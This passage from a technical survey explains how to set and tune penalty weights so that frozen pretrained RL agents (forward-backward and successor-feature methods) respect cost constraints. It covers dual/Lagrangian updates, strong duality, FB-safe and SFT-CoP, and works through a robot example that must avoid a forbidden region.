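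D and K are also hard to obtain, because computing them exactly means examining every policy from every state, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, they take K = 1 and set the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far. This gap widens if the agent keeps falling into unsafe states. For the original robot, whose values lie between 0 and 1, this rule would give λ = 1. If the goal gave a reward at every step, the rule would give λ = 10. Both fall inside the working range, so the rule at least follows the scale of the reward.

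They tested it on agents that learn the task and the penalty together. In a grid world with lava, agents trained with small penalties fell in, while large penalties slowed training. In a harder version of a Safety Gym task, a simulated robot steers to a goal between hazards, and any collision ends the run. Agents trained with three standard algorithms, two of them constrained methods with a cost limit of zero, kept colliding often. The agent with the learned penalty collided far less but earned less reward.

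A large penalty reduces the goal's share of a frozen agent's task vector rather than slowing its training. As λ grows, z_R − λz_C points more nearly along −z_C. Touati and Ollivier compress z to a bounded length before passing it to F, so the goal's share of the vector approaches zero. If z_R and z_C are equally long, a λ of 8.4 leaves the goal with about a tenth of the total weight, and small errors in F can then outweigh the goal's effect.

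### Violations that come late

Discounting shrinks a penalty at step t by a factor of γᵗ. It shrinks rewards too, so the weight λ needed to deter a violation depends on the delay between the reward and the violation. Suppose the robot can collect a reward of 1 at step 4 but will then certainly slide into X for one step. If the slide also happens at step 4, any weight above 1 deters it. If it happens at step 26, the weight has to exceed 0.9⁻²² = 10.2. With a delay of a hundred steps, the weight has to exceed 37,000, and it keeps growing with the delay, so no fixed λ works for every delay.

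Another side effect of a very large λ is that it favours the route with the lowest discounted cost, which may not be the one least likely to enter X. Suppose the robot could choose only between route B, which has a one-in-ten chance of entering X, and the route from the earlier example, which is certain to enter X at step 26. With a large enough λ, it would choose the route that is certain to enter.

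Jiang and colleagues remove the effect of discounting by dividing the penalty at step t by γᵗ, so that a violation lowers the return by the same amount whenever it happens. Their agent trains with these penalties and observes its accumulated cost as part of the state. A frozen agent, by contrast, has its discount built into F. The user can raise the weight to λ/γᵗ during the run, which cancels the discounting of the steps already taken, but the agent still discounts the steps ahead. Pretraining with a discount closer to 1 helps more. With a discount of 0.99, the weight needed for the slide at step 26 falls from 10.2 to 1.25.

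### Forbidden regions in two mazes and Ms. Pacman

Touati and Ollivier proposed the penalty in their original FB paper and tried it on agents trained only to explore. To reach a position g₀ while avoiding positions g₁, …, g_k, they set

z = B(g₀) − λ(B(g₁) + … + B(g_k)).

They tested this in a four-room grid of 11 by 11 tiles, in a continuous maze where each move has a little random noise, and in Ms. Pacman. In all three, the trajectories they show reach the target and avoid the forbidden positions. In Ms. Pacman, the agent takes a longer path because a monster appears on the direct one. A contour plot for the continuous maze shows that the agent's value estimates dip around the forbidden region, so the agent does not avoid it just by luck.

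So the experiment shows that the vector arithmetic can work, but little more. The paper gives no violation counts and no value for λ, so we can't tell how many penalty weights would have failed or how often the agent enters a forbidden position over many runs. Avoiding a few positions in a maze is also an easy test, since the agent could usually take a short detour.

The λ in Touati and Ollivier's formula differs slightly from the λ in R − λC. The usual encoding averages over the training data, which weights each state by how often it occurs there. Their shortcut adds up B at chosen points without those weights, and they note that λ has to make up for this. If the data contain a forbidden position ten times as often as the goal, a λ of 1 in the shortcut penalises that position by only a tenth of the goal's reward. In the robot example, this would be too little to keep it out of X. Doubling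 the number of points marking a region also roughly doubles its penalty. A user who has the stored states can avoid both problems by computing z_R and z_C as averages over them.

### FB-safe

In June 2025, Min, an undergraduate at Seoul National University, ran a more quantitative test of FB-safe, which switches from the policy for R to the policy for R − λC whenever its warning signal exceeds the limit. The warning signal is the highest discounted cost any policy could incur. Min describes the second policy as a recovery controller that steers the agent back to safety.

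The tests used BulletSafetyGym, a set of simulated tasks for a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". According to *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), the Run tasks reward moving forward, the Circle tasks reward moving along a circle, and both penalize leaving a safe region, with Run also penalizing going too fast. The accompanying datasets contain both safe and unsafe trajectories. This matters for FB because B can't learn to tell X apart from other places if the data contain no states in X.

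Min ran each method with three random seeds, for 20 episodes each, at cost limits of 10, 20 and 40. FB-safe had seen neither the reward nor the cost during training, yet its costs were no higher than those of four established methods that had trained with both.

A policy can look safe on average while breaking one of the limits. The benchmark divides each policy's total cost by the limit and counts a score below 1 as safe. Min then averages the scores over three limits, 10, 20 and 40. A policy that always incurs a cost of 15 scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, for an average of 0.875, even though it breaks the limit of 10 every time. The limits are also fairly loose. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports its main results on the same family of tasks at a limit of 5.

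Limits of this size also cause a problem for the warning signal, because it is a discounted sum and the limits apply to undiscounted totals. If each step adds at most 1 to the total, the signal cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). With a discount factor of 0.9, that maximum is 10, so the agent would never switch to the penalised policy under a limit of 20 or 40, however dangerous its position. With a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum is 100 and the switch can work.

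The choice of λ is the weakest part. Min sets

λ = E[R(s)]/E[C(s)],

averaged over the training data, so that reward and penalty balance across the dataset. This ties λ to how often the data happen to visit the goal and X. Suppose that out of every 1,000 stored states, 1 is at the robot's goal and 10 are in X. Then λ = 0.1, and the robot crosses X. With the numbers reversed, λ = 10. Even the choice of zero for the reward matters. A reward of 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else leads to the same optimal behaviour, in a run that never ends, as a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. But it makes the average reward negative, and so λ too, and the agent would then earn a bonus for entering X.

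When Min varied λ, small values failed to prevent risky behaviour, while large ones lowered the cost but also reduced the reward, much as in the robot example. Min lists this sensitivity as the method's main limitation and suggests tuning λ automatically, which the next section covers.

Switching between policies can also trap a robot in a loop, which a constant penalty cannot do. Each policy is optimal for its own reward on the assumption that it stays in control. If the shortest path to the goal leads through X, the first policy may move the robot up to X, the second may move it back until the warning stops, and the first may then move it up to X again. In this loop, the robot incurs little cost but never reaches the goal.

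### Better task vectors

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang et al., 2026) presents BLS, a method for improving the vector z itself. Least-squares fits tend to neglect small regions, so BLS keeps the agent frozen and adjusts z by gradient descent. It divides the stored states into high-reward and low-reward groups and widens the gap between their fitted rewards, while a second term keeps the fit close to the least-squares one. The extra computation is negligible.

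In a medium-sized maze, BLS raised an FB agent's success rate from 77.5% to 88.8%, but in one of the large mazes the rate fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. Performance improved on 42 of 45 humanoid control tasks.

A penalised reward doesn't fit this scheme well because it has three levels: high at the goal, zero on ordinary floor and negative in X. Tu and colleagues use a single threshold between the groups. If the threshold is just below the goal's reward, X and the ordinary floor fall in the same group, so the method doesn't separate them. If it is just below zero, the method separates X from the floor but leaves the goal and the floor in the same group. Two thresholds would be a natural extension.

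The Soft FB method of Bagatella and colleagues drops the formula for z. It searches over task vectors and keeps the one whose policy has the best estimated score, and the score doesn't have to come from a reward function. This would allow a penalty on only the part of the expected cost that exceeds the limit b:

V_r − λ × max(V_c − b, 0).

With b = 0.1, route B incurs no penalty for any λ. There is no longer an upper threshold, so any λ above 0.32 gives the right route. Min described a similar objective, applied to the cost of each run, as the ideal for FB-safe, but replaced it with R − λC to make it tractable. The difficulty is now estimating V_c, because an estimate that is too low leaves part of the violation unpenalized.

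Some agents in neighbouring fields can accept a new cost limit after training. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one policy that works across many limits, using a penalty weight that adapts during training. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does something similar for agents that adapt to a new task from their recent experience, without changing their weights. The first method learns from data already labelled with costs, so its user can change how much cost is acceptable but can't mark a new region as X.

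### Penalising variance instead

Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, subtract a penalty for unpredictability. Their agent learns the usual successor features ψ and also Σ, which records how much the feature totals vary from run to run and how they vary together. For a new task with weights w, it scores each action by

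ψ·w + (β/2) wᵀΣw.

The first term is the expected return and wᵀΣw is its variance. A negative β makes the agent averse to risk. The formula approximates a standard measure of risk-adjusted return. Like ordinary successor features, it needs no training for a new w, but Σ must be learned in advance. An FB agent stores only averages, so a user can't add a variance penalty to a frozen one.

The agent chooses among its stored policies by applying generalised policy improvement to the risk-adjusted score. As with ordinary rewards, the combined policy is guaranteed to do at least as well on that score as each stored policy, up to approximation error. In a small grid world with traps, Gimelfarb and colleagues found that an agent that took variance into account combined two stored policies into a fairly safe route, while an agent that used only averages did not find one from the same two policies.

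Their main tests used a four-room grid and a simulated robot arm. Some grid cells held traps that had a small probability of going off and ending the run, and the objects' values changed across 128 tasks. The risk-averse agent set off fewer and fewer traps as the tasks went on, while the ordinary one set off slightly more. The risk-averse agent also collected less reward, because it avoided the objects in the two risky rooms. The arm learned to hover close to targets in hazardous areas without entering those areas.

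Penalizing variance works when danger shows up as an occasional loss, but it also penalizes unexpectedly high rewards. For example, a harmless object worth 0 or 2 with equal probability has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. With β = −2, the setting in the four-room tests, it scores 0, so the agent has no reason to pick it up.

Variance can also completely miss visits to the forbidden area X. Route A enters X every time, so its cost has zero variance. Route B enters X one time in ten, so its cost varies. With λ = 0.4, an agent that ignores variance correctly prefers route B, by 0.404 to 0.332, but a strong enough aversion to variance makes it switch to route A. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that variance cannot capture every kind of risk. They return to an explicit cost with a limit, and their method finds λ automatically.

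## Finding the penalty weight with a dual method

The right penalty weight λ depends on facts that the user usually doesn't have. With a dual method, the user has to supply only the cost limit b. The method repeatedly tries a value of λ, compares the cost of the resulting policy with b, then raises λ if the cost is above b and lowers it if it is below b.

### The Lagrangian and the update for λ

The Lagrangian of the constrained MDP charges a policy λ for each unit of cost above the limit and credits it λ for each unit below:

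L(π,λ) = V_r^π − λ(V_c^π − b).

For a fixed λ, the term λb is a constant, so the policy with the highest L is also the best policy for the penalised reward R − λC. The dual function gives the score of that policy:

d(λ) = max over π of L(π,λ).

A policy that meets the limit has V_c − b ≤ 0, so its score is at least its reward. For every λ, d(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the reward of any such policy. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this bound.

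With a limit of 0.1, each of the robot's options scores along a straight line in λ:

- Route A: 0.656 − 0.710λ
- Route B: 0.430 + 0.034λ
- Standing still: 0.1λ

The dual function d equals the highest line at each λ. It falls along A's line to its minimum of 0.441 at λ = 0.303, rises along B's line until λ = 6.56, and then rises faster along the line for standing still. The maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex, so any local minimum of d is also its global minimum, however complicated the environment is.

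At any λ, the slope of d is b − V_c, where V_c is the cost of the policy that is best for that λ. Stepping downhill gives the dual update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_c − b)),

where η is a step size. Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0 and η = 1. It picks route A, which exceeds the limit by 0.71, so λ rises to 0.71. That is inside the range from 0.303 to 6.56, and the robot switches to route B after a single update.

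### Strong duality

The lowest value of d is 0.441, slightly more than the reward of 0.430 for route B. The robot can get an expected reward of 0.441 by taking route A with probability 0.046 and route B otherwise, which makes its expected cost exactly 0.1. Strong duality means that the lowest value of d always equals the best reward available within the limit, as it does here.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that strong duality holds for discounted problems if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

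Their result is not obvious, because V_r and V_c are neither concave nor convex functions of the policy. The proof uses the discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these times. For any two policies and any mixing proportion, there is a third policy whose times are that mix of theirs, so its reward and cost are the same mix of their rewards and costs. If we plot each policy's cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis, the points therefore fill a convex region. A straight line can touch the upper edge of this region where the cost equals the limit b, and its slope is the optimal weight λ*.

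Slater's condition keeps the line from being vertical, which would correspond to an infinite weight. It also gives a bound on λ*. If some policy earns V_r† at a cost V_c† below the limit, then

λ* ≤ (best compliant reward − V_r†)/(b − V_c†).

Standing still has a slack of 0.1, which gives λ* ≤ 4.41. Route B has a smaller slack but a much higher reward, and gives λ* ≤ 0.303, which is the exact value of λ*.

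Costs can't be negative, so a limit of zero never satisfies Slater's condition, and the update can't lower λ. With exact costs, λ climbs past 6.56 and the robot stands still, which is the only way it can comply. If the cost estimate is 0.01 too high, λ keeps growing even while the robot stands still. A user who wants zero cost should set a small positive limit, larger than the likely error, or use a different method.

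Strong duality can also fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy must meet the limit in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a gap between the two values, and the gap disappears once the uncertain probability is known. So the theorem doesn't apply if the user knows only that the robot slips between 5% and 20% of the time and wants a guarantee over that whole range.

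### Running the search on a frozen agent

Finding the best policy for each λ is the slow part of a dual method. The basic algorithm of Paternain and colleagues has to solve the penalised task with reinforcement learning before every update of λ. Most practical methods save time by updating the policy and λ together, so the policy is always somewhat out of date for the current λ.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) explains why an ordinary Q-network adapts slowly to changes in λ. The network learns a single number for each action, which combines how the environment works with the current λ. When λ changes a lot, the network has to relearn all of its values, even though the environment is the same.

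A pretrained agent has already done this work. An exact FB agent holds an optimal policy for every reward function, including R − λC for every λ. The dual method then becomes a short calculation at test time:

1. Compute z_R and z_C from the stored states, and set λ = 0.
2. Set z = z_R − λz_C.
3. Estimate the cost of π_z from the starting state s₀ as F(s₀,a,z)ᵀz_C, where a is the first action of π_z.
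4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(estimated cost − b)), and go back to step 2.

Each round needs only a few evaluations of the networks, and the robot doesn't have to move. As before, F takes as input the vector the agent will follow, and z_C must keep its original length.

It is debatable whether this loop still counts as zero-shot. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) quotes a definition that requires the agent to produce its policy "via only elementary computations without any further planning or learning". The loop adjusts a number using feedback, but it doesn't change any network weights or collect experience. That puts it in what Di Ventura and colleagues call the fuzzy region.

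Paternain and colleagues bound how many updates the method needs. To bring the dual function to within ηB/2 + δ + ε of the optimum, it takes at most

(λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηε)

updates, where λ₀ is the starting value, ε is a tolerance that the user chooses and B is the square of the largest possible excess cost. At a discount of 0.9, B is about 100 for the robot. Getting both ηB/2 and ε down to 0.01 then requires η = 0.0002 and up to 23,000 updates. This is a worst case, and with only one constraint there is a faster way. The cost of the best policy never rises as λ grows, so the user can repeatedly halve an interval. Starting from the range 0 to 6.56, ten halvings locate the threshold to within 0.007.

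More updates do not reduce δ, the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best policy for R − λC. Training a policy for longer can reduce δ, but a frozen agent's δ is fixed. Paternain and colleagues show the effect of such limits in a small grid-world experiment, where an agent has to cross one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved the task exactly for each λ, the gap between the dual value and the true optimum vanished. When the policy had to treat groups of neighbouring cells alike, the gap grew with the size of the groups, and with the largest groups the agent did not learn to reach the goal. An FB agent with a small d similarly blurs neighbouring states.

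### Estimated costs and measured costs

Because the loop uses estimated costs, errors in the estimates affect the final λ. If every estimate is 20% too low, λ stops rising when the estimated cost falls to 0.1, while the true cost is still 0.125.

Bagatella and colleagues also relied on estimates when they tested their search over task vectors on a constrained objective. On a simulated walking robot, the four versions they tried had average scores between −0.10 and 0.23. Policies picked at random from an FB agent averaged 0.13, and the margins of error were around 0.2 or 0.3. So the search had no detectable benefit on that task, although it helped on several others.

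The alternative is to run the policy and update λ with the cost it actually incurs. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain et al., 2021) trains one policy that takes λ as an input, so it learns how to act for every penalty weight. When deployed, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps with the current λ, adds up the cost, updates λ and continues. An FB agent offers the same kind of policy through z_R − λz_C, but its user can also choose a new reward and a new cost.

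The method meets the limit on average because each update raises λ by at least η times the excess cost in that period. If λ starts at 0, the average excess over K periods is therefore at most λ_K/(ηK). With η = 0.1 and a λ of 1 after 1,000 periods, the average excess is at most 0.01. Even with poor policies, the method meets the limit in the long run as long as λ doesn't keep growing in proportion to K. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average meets the limit with probability one if some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit, rewards and costs are bounded, and the measured totals are unbiased. The average reward also comes within a constant times η of the optimum, but this requires the best policy for each λ.

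Measured costs can correct some of the errors in the agent's representation. Suppose the encoding keeps only a sixth of the cost in X, as on the ring of tiles. The robot at first ignores the penalty, so the measured cost stays high and λ climbs to six times the value it would otherwise have reached, which compensates for the error in scale. An error in the ranking of routes is more serious. With the coarse zones from the earlier example, the agent estimates that route B costs more than route A, so raising λ never makes it choose B. It crosses X until λ reaches 2.69, stands still while λ falls, and then crosses X again.

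The robot also has to violate the limit before λ can increase. With λ starting at 0, it walks through X on its first attempt, so a limit that must hold on every run needs a different approach, which a later section describes.

### Changing the cost of a trained agent

Girstl and colleagues tested how well successor features handle a new cost region. Their agent, SafeDSR, has one set of successor features, with separate weights for reward and cost. It uses these to compute a Q-value for reward, Q_r, and another for cost, Q_c, and takes the action with the highest Q_r − λQ_c. Since λ is used only to choose actions, the agent can change it immediately. After each episode, the agent updates λ using the cost it measured.

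The agent moves through a maze with a slightly random step length. It gets a reward of 1 at the goal, loses 0.01 per step and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a marked cell, with a cost limit of 5 per episode. Girstl and colleagues first trained it with the marked cells arranged in a diamond, then rearranged them into a large square or an inverted diamond, which largely swapped the marked and unmarked cells.

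The agent was adapted in three stages: first the reward and cost weights, then λ, and finally the whole network, for another 100,000 gradient steps. For the square, changing the weights alone shifted the agent's paths towards the new permitted area. The agent also found a way through the inverted diamond. Adjusting λ helped only in some cases.

The features mattered more. Agents that had first seen random observations from the whole maze, without any information about how to move through it, generally adapted better, and continued training tended to help them. Continued training sometimes made the other agents worse, which Girstl and colleagues attribute to poor features in areas those agents had previously avoided. A pretrained agent could have the same problem if a new constraint sends it through places that its data rarely include.

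SafeDSR is also limited because its successor features describe the future under the policy it had when training stopped. After λ changes, the agent picks a better next action, but it still computes each action's value as if it would follow the old policy afterwards. FB avoids this by passing the new z to F.

### SFT-CoP

Feng and colleagues combined the dual update with a library of policies in a method called SFT-CoP (Successor Feature Transfer for Constrained Policies). It starts with N source policies, each learned on an earlier task, and their successor features ψ. A new task has reward weights w_r and constraint weights w_u. The dot products ψ·w_r and ψ·w_u give each source policy's reward and constraint values on the new task.

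Feng and colleagues require V_u ≥ τ, where u is a utility that is high when the agent is safe (the paper writes it as c). Setting u to 1 minus the cost converts a cost limit into this form. The robot's limit of 0.1 then becomes τ = 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, because a robot that never enters X collects a utility of 1 at every step, for a total of 10.

To choose an action, SFT-CoP extends generalised policy improvement to include the constraint:

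π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of [Q_r^{πᵢ}(s,a) + λQ_u^{πᵢ}(s,a)].

The agent follows whichever source policy currently offers the best combination of reward and safety. To find λ, it alternates between two steps:

1. Pick the source policy i with the highest V_r^{πᵢ} + λ(V_u^{πᵢ} − τ).
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ − η(V_u^{πᵢ} − τ)).

The second step follows from the Lagrangian, whose derivative with respect to λ is V_u − τ (V_c − τ in the paper's notation). The paper's update has V_r − τ instead, which is evidently a misprint, because λ would then fall whenever the reward was high, no matter how unsafe the policy was.

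A list of N policies is not a convex set, so strong duality doesn't hold. Feng and colleagues therefore allow mixtures of the source policies and assume that at least one mixture meets the constraint. They print this condition without a strict inequality, but the duality theorem they cite requires one. The loop still only has to compare the N original policies, because a mixture's score is an average of their scores and can't exceed the highest. Feng and colleagues prove that λ converges if the step sizes shrink towards zero at a suitable rate, such as 1/t. If the values come from sampled runs, λ approaches the correct value as the number of runs grows.

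The correct λ here depends on the policies in the robot's library and may differ from the correct λ for the task. If the library contains routes A and B, λ converges to 0.303. If it contains only route A and standing still, λ converges to 0.81. If it contains only route A, every round raises λ by the same amount, so λ never converges.

The optimal λ also depends on the state, so SFT-CoP recalculates it as the agent moves, either at every step or periodically. If the limit stays the same, recalculating λ makes the constraint stricter. Suppose the limit is 0.07 and Route B has an expected cost of 0.066 at the start. One step later, the slippery spot is closer and the expected cost is 0.073. The loop then raises λ, and the robot may abandon a route that met the limit when it set out.

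### What the SFT-CoP bound says

Let λⱼ be the optimal weight for the new task j, λᵢ the optimal weight for source task i, and λ̃ the weight that the agent uses. Feng and colleagues bound the difference between the Lagrangian score of the optimal policy and that of the transferred policy. It is at most the smallest value, over all source tasks i, of

2/(1−γ) × [φ_max‖w_{r,j} − w_{r,i}‖ + φ_max‖λⱼw_{u,j} − λᵢw_{u,i}‖ + |λⱼ − λ̃| + ε(1+λ̃)] + 2τ|λⱼ − λᵢ|.

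Here φ_max is the largest length of the feature vector, and ε is the largest error in the estimated Q-values.

The term with w_r measures how much the new reward differs from the source task's reward. One similar source task is enough to make it small, since the bound uses the best source task i. The term with w_u compares the constraints after multiplying each by its own penalty weight. Two tasks with the same forbidden area can therefore differ in this term, for instance because one has a high reward inside the area and needs a larger λ.

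|λⱼ − λ̃| is the error in the penalty weight. The factor in front is 20 when γ = 0.9, so an error of 0.1 adds 2 to the bound, about three times the most that the robot can earn.

The term ε(1+λ̃) accounts for errors in the Q-values. The agent ranks actions by Q_r + λ̃Q_u, so an error of ε in Q_r shifts the score by ε, and the same error in Q_u shifts it by λ̃ε. Raising λ as a precaution can therefore make the agent's choices less reliable, because a large weight magnifies small errors in the constraint value until they determine which action the agent takes. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this part of the bound is 0.26 at λ̃ = 0.303 and 1.5 at λ̃ = 6.56.

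The final term, 2τ|λⱼ − λᵢ|, depends heavily on how the user writes the constraint. If u is 1 minus the cost, τ is 9.9, and a difference of 0.1 between the weights adds almost 2. The experiments instead define u as minus the cost, so τ has a magnitude of only 0.1 and the term is nearly zero.

If an agent has an optimal policy for every reward, the new task is effectively one of the source tasks. The theoretical advantage of a pretrained agent over a small library is that the three terms that compare tasks are then zero, leaving only the error in λ and the errors in the values.

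The bound applies to the Lagrangian score and doesn't limit the violation. At λ = 0.303, route A scores 0.441, the same as the optimum. A robot that walks through X every time would therefore show no difference from the optimal score, even though it incurs eight times the permitted cost.

### The SFT-CoP experiments

Feng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. Four-Room and Reacher adapt the four-room grid and the robot arm that Gimelfarb and colleagues used. In Four-Room, the goal is worth 2, each object is worth between −1 and 1, and each step in a trap has a cost of 0.1. There are again 128 tasks. In Reacher, the arm's workspace contains six unsafe circles. Two of the four training targets are at the centre of a circle, so the arm has to give up some reward and stop at the edge. In SafetyGym, a robot passes two buttons on its way to a goal, and one of the buttons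 is inside a trap.

SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures of the transfer methods, which included ordinary successor features and the variance penalty of Gimelfarb and colleagues. It also clearly outperformed two constrained methods that learned every task from scratch. Those methods did not have time to converge. On Reacher, for example, one needed about 350,000 steps to learn a safe policy, but each task lasted only 100,000.

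SFT-CoP was still learning during these tests and took random actions to explore, 12% of the time in Four-Room. When Feng and colleagues switched off exploration after task 64, violations almost stopped, which is closer to how a frozen agent would behave. In another test, they kept the estimate of λ but no longer combined several source policies. Failures stayed at a similar level, but the agent collected less reward. This suggests that λ provided most of the safety, while the library of source policies provided most of the reward.

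In Four-Room, estimating λ led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. Updating the estimate less often increased the number of failures, but there were still far fewer than with either fixed weight.

This comparison is weak evidence of how a well-chosen fixed weight would have done. An object can be worth up to 1, while a step in a trap has a cost of only 0.1, so with λ = 1 the value of a good object outweighs the penalty for several steps in a trap. The cost limit was also extremely strict, at 0.000005. With the discount of 0.95, a single certain step in a trap breaks this limit unless it is at least 194 steps away, and an episode lasts 200. The dual loop used an initial step size of 1,000, so an excess cost of 0.05 would immediately raise λ from 0 to 50. Staying under the limit could then lower λ by at most 0.005 per update, so in effect the loop set a large penalty and kept it. A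 fixed weight of 50 might have worked just as well, although the user would have had to know to choose it.

The method also followed looser limits. When Feng and colleagues varied the threshold, the constraint values changed with it, and tighter thresholds led to fewer failures.

### Reward-free learning is enough in principle

*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) proves that an agent that has explored well enough to optimise any reward can also solve constrained problems with little extra data, at least in environments simple enough to analyse. In these environments, the agent can therefore explore before the constraint is specified.

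The method starts from a reward-free algorithm, which explores for a number of episodes of H steps each without seeing rewards or costs. Afterwards, the algorithm receives samples of the reward and the costs for the steps it recorded. It must be able to produce a policy within ε of the optimum for every weighted combination of these signals.

The algorithm solves the constrained problem as a series of such combinations. For a given target level of reward, it checks whether some policy can reach that level and respect the limits. It keeps a vector of weights θ, which plays the role of λ. In each round it uses the reward-free algorithm to find the best policy for the current weights, runs that policy for one episode, and shifts θ towards whichever requirement the policy missed. A binary search over the target level finds the highest reward compatible with the limits.

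For one target level, this adds about H² log(d/δ)/ε² episodes to those the reward-free algorithm already needs, where d is the number of signals and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The binary search multiplies the total by a logarithmic factor. Reward-free exploration itself takes about min(d,S) × H⁴SA/ε² episodes in an environment with S states and A actions, again ignoring logarithms and constants. That is at least H²SA times the number of extra episodes, or about a million times for a grid world with 104 states, four actions and episodes of 50 steps.

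The theorem has several assumptions:

- Every episode has the same length and starts in the same state.
- Rewards and costs are bounded, and the limits apply to their expected totals.
- The environment has a manageable number of states and actions, or its transitions and rewards are linear in features that the agent knows.
- The reward-free algorithm is accurate for all weightings at once.

The last of these is the hardest for a practical zero-shot agent to meet. The paper's algorithms collect their own data to cover the whole environment, then plan with a learned model of it. An FB agent often learns from a fixed dataset, and with a finite d there is no guarantee of such accuracy.

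"Little extra data" also means little compared with the data used for exploration. With H = 50 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 10,000 new episodes before constants and logarithms, which is a lot for someone who wants a robot to cross a room now. Estimating the costs from F and B avoids these episodes but introduces the errors described above. The algorithm outputs a uniform mixture of the policies from all the rounds, and any one of them may break the limit.

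### Why λ oscillates

The robot's first update took λ from 0 to 0.71 and switched it to route B. If the loop continues with η = 1, it goes as follows:

| Round | λ at the start | Route | Cost minus limit | λ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 0.710 | 0.710 |
| 2 | 0.710 | B | −0.034 | 0.676 |
| 13 | 0.332 | B | −0.034 | 0.297 |
| 14 | 0.297 | A | 0.710 | 1.007 |
| 15 | 1.007 | B | −0.034 | 0.973 |

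Route B stays under the budget, so λ drifts below 0.303 and the robot crosses X again. In the long run, this happens about once every 22 rounds. The average cost over all rounds is then 0.1 and the average reward is 0.441, which is the optimum. A smaller step size reduces the swings in λ, but the robot takes route A just as often.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) write in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that dual methods often oscillate and violate constraints in practice. They mention two remedies, both of which they describe as sensitive to their settings. One adjusts λ with a PID controller, which responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The other, the augmented Lagrangian, changes the objective to make it more stable.

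PID control had mixed results in the experiments of Girstl and colleagues. In a maze with one room, two methods with PID control reached the goal within the cost limit more than 80% of the time by the end of training, compared with about 70% for SafeDSR, which uses a simpler update. With two rooms, only SafeDSR exceeded 60%, and with three rooms, only SafeDSR exceeded 30%. One of the PID methods reacted so strongly to the marked cells that it got stuck in corners. Girstl and colleagues tuned SafeDSR for these mazes but ran most of the other methods with default settings, which may explain part of the difference.

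λ can oscillate for two reasons, and a frozen agent removes only one of them, the policy's delay in responding to a new λ. During ordinary training, the cost stays high while the policy adapts, so λ keeps rising and overshoots. PID control can reduce this overshoot. A pretrained agent avoids the delay because it gets the policy for the new λ as soon as it computes the new z.

The robot also oscillates because its behaviour jumps from one route to the other at λ = 0.303. No route has a cost of exactly 0.1, so λ keeps changing. With shrinking step sizes, as in the convergence proof of Feng and colleagues, λ does approach 0.303, but the two routes tie there, and the right λ alone doesn't tell the robot which to take. The next section deals with this problem. The other convergence results also don't guarantee that the policy in use when the loop stops respects the limit. The theorem of Paternain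 and colleagues concerns the value of the dual function, and that of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues concerns the average over a long run.

One way to remove the jump is to make the agent's behaviour change gradually. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with exact training, the time a Soft FB policy spends in each state varies smoothly with z, whereas an ordinary FB policy can change abruptly. As λ passed 0.303, a Soft FB robot would gradually take route A less often, and the loop could settle where the expected cost is 0.1. The randomness that makes this possible also affects the robot's other actions, including those next to X.

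A user can also stop adjusting λ once it is high enough. Hazra and colleagues use a fixed weight and penalise mainly the cost above the limit. They state that this gives the optimal constrained policy whenever the weight is at least λ*. That claim is too strong, because their penalty also includes a small bonus for staying below the limit. With a weight of 1, the robot would choose route B alone over the optimal mixture of A and B, because the bonus is worth more than the mixture's extra reward. The robot would still stay below the limit, and in this example it would lose only 0.01 in reward.

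## When no single penalty weight gives the right policy

Suppose the user relaxes the robot's limit on expected cost from 0.1 to 0.4. Route A has a cost of 0.81, so the robot still can't take it every time. Route B has a cost of only 0.066, so taking it every time wastes most of the allowance. The robot does best by taking route A on 45% of runs and route B on the other 55%:

- Expected cost: 0.449 × 0.81 + 0.551 × 0.066 = 0.4
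- Expected reward: 0.449 × 0.656 + 0.551 × 0.430 = 0.532

No penalty weight produces this behaviour. The robot still switches from route A to route B at λ = 0.303, where the two routes and every mixture of them tie. The correct λ is 0.303 for every limit between 0.066 and 0.81, including the limit of 0.1, where the best mixture used route A on fewer than 5% of runs, so λ doesn't determine how the robot should divide its runs.

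Settling for route B loses only 0.01 in reward when the limit is 0.1, but 0.101 when the limit is 0.4, which is about a fifth of the reward the robot could have earned.

### Corners and edges

On the plot of reward against cost from the previous section, standing still is at (0, 0), route B at (0.066, 0.430) and route A at (0.81, 0.656). Mixtures fill in the straight lines between these points. The upper boundary of what the robot can achieve therefore has a steep edge from standing still to B, with slope 6.56, and a flatter edge from B to A, with slope 0.303.

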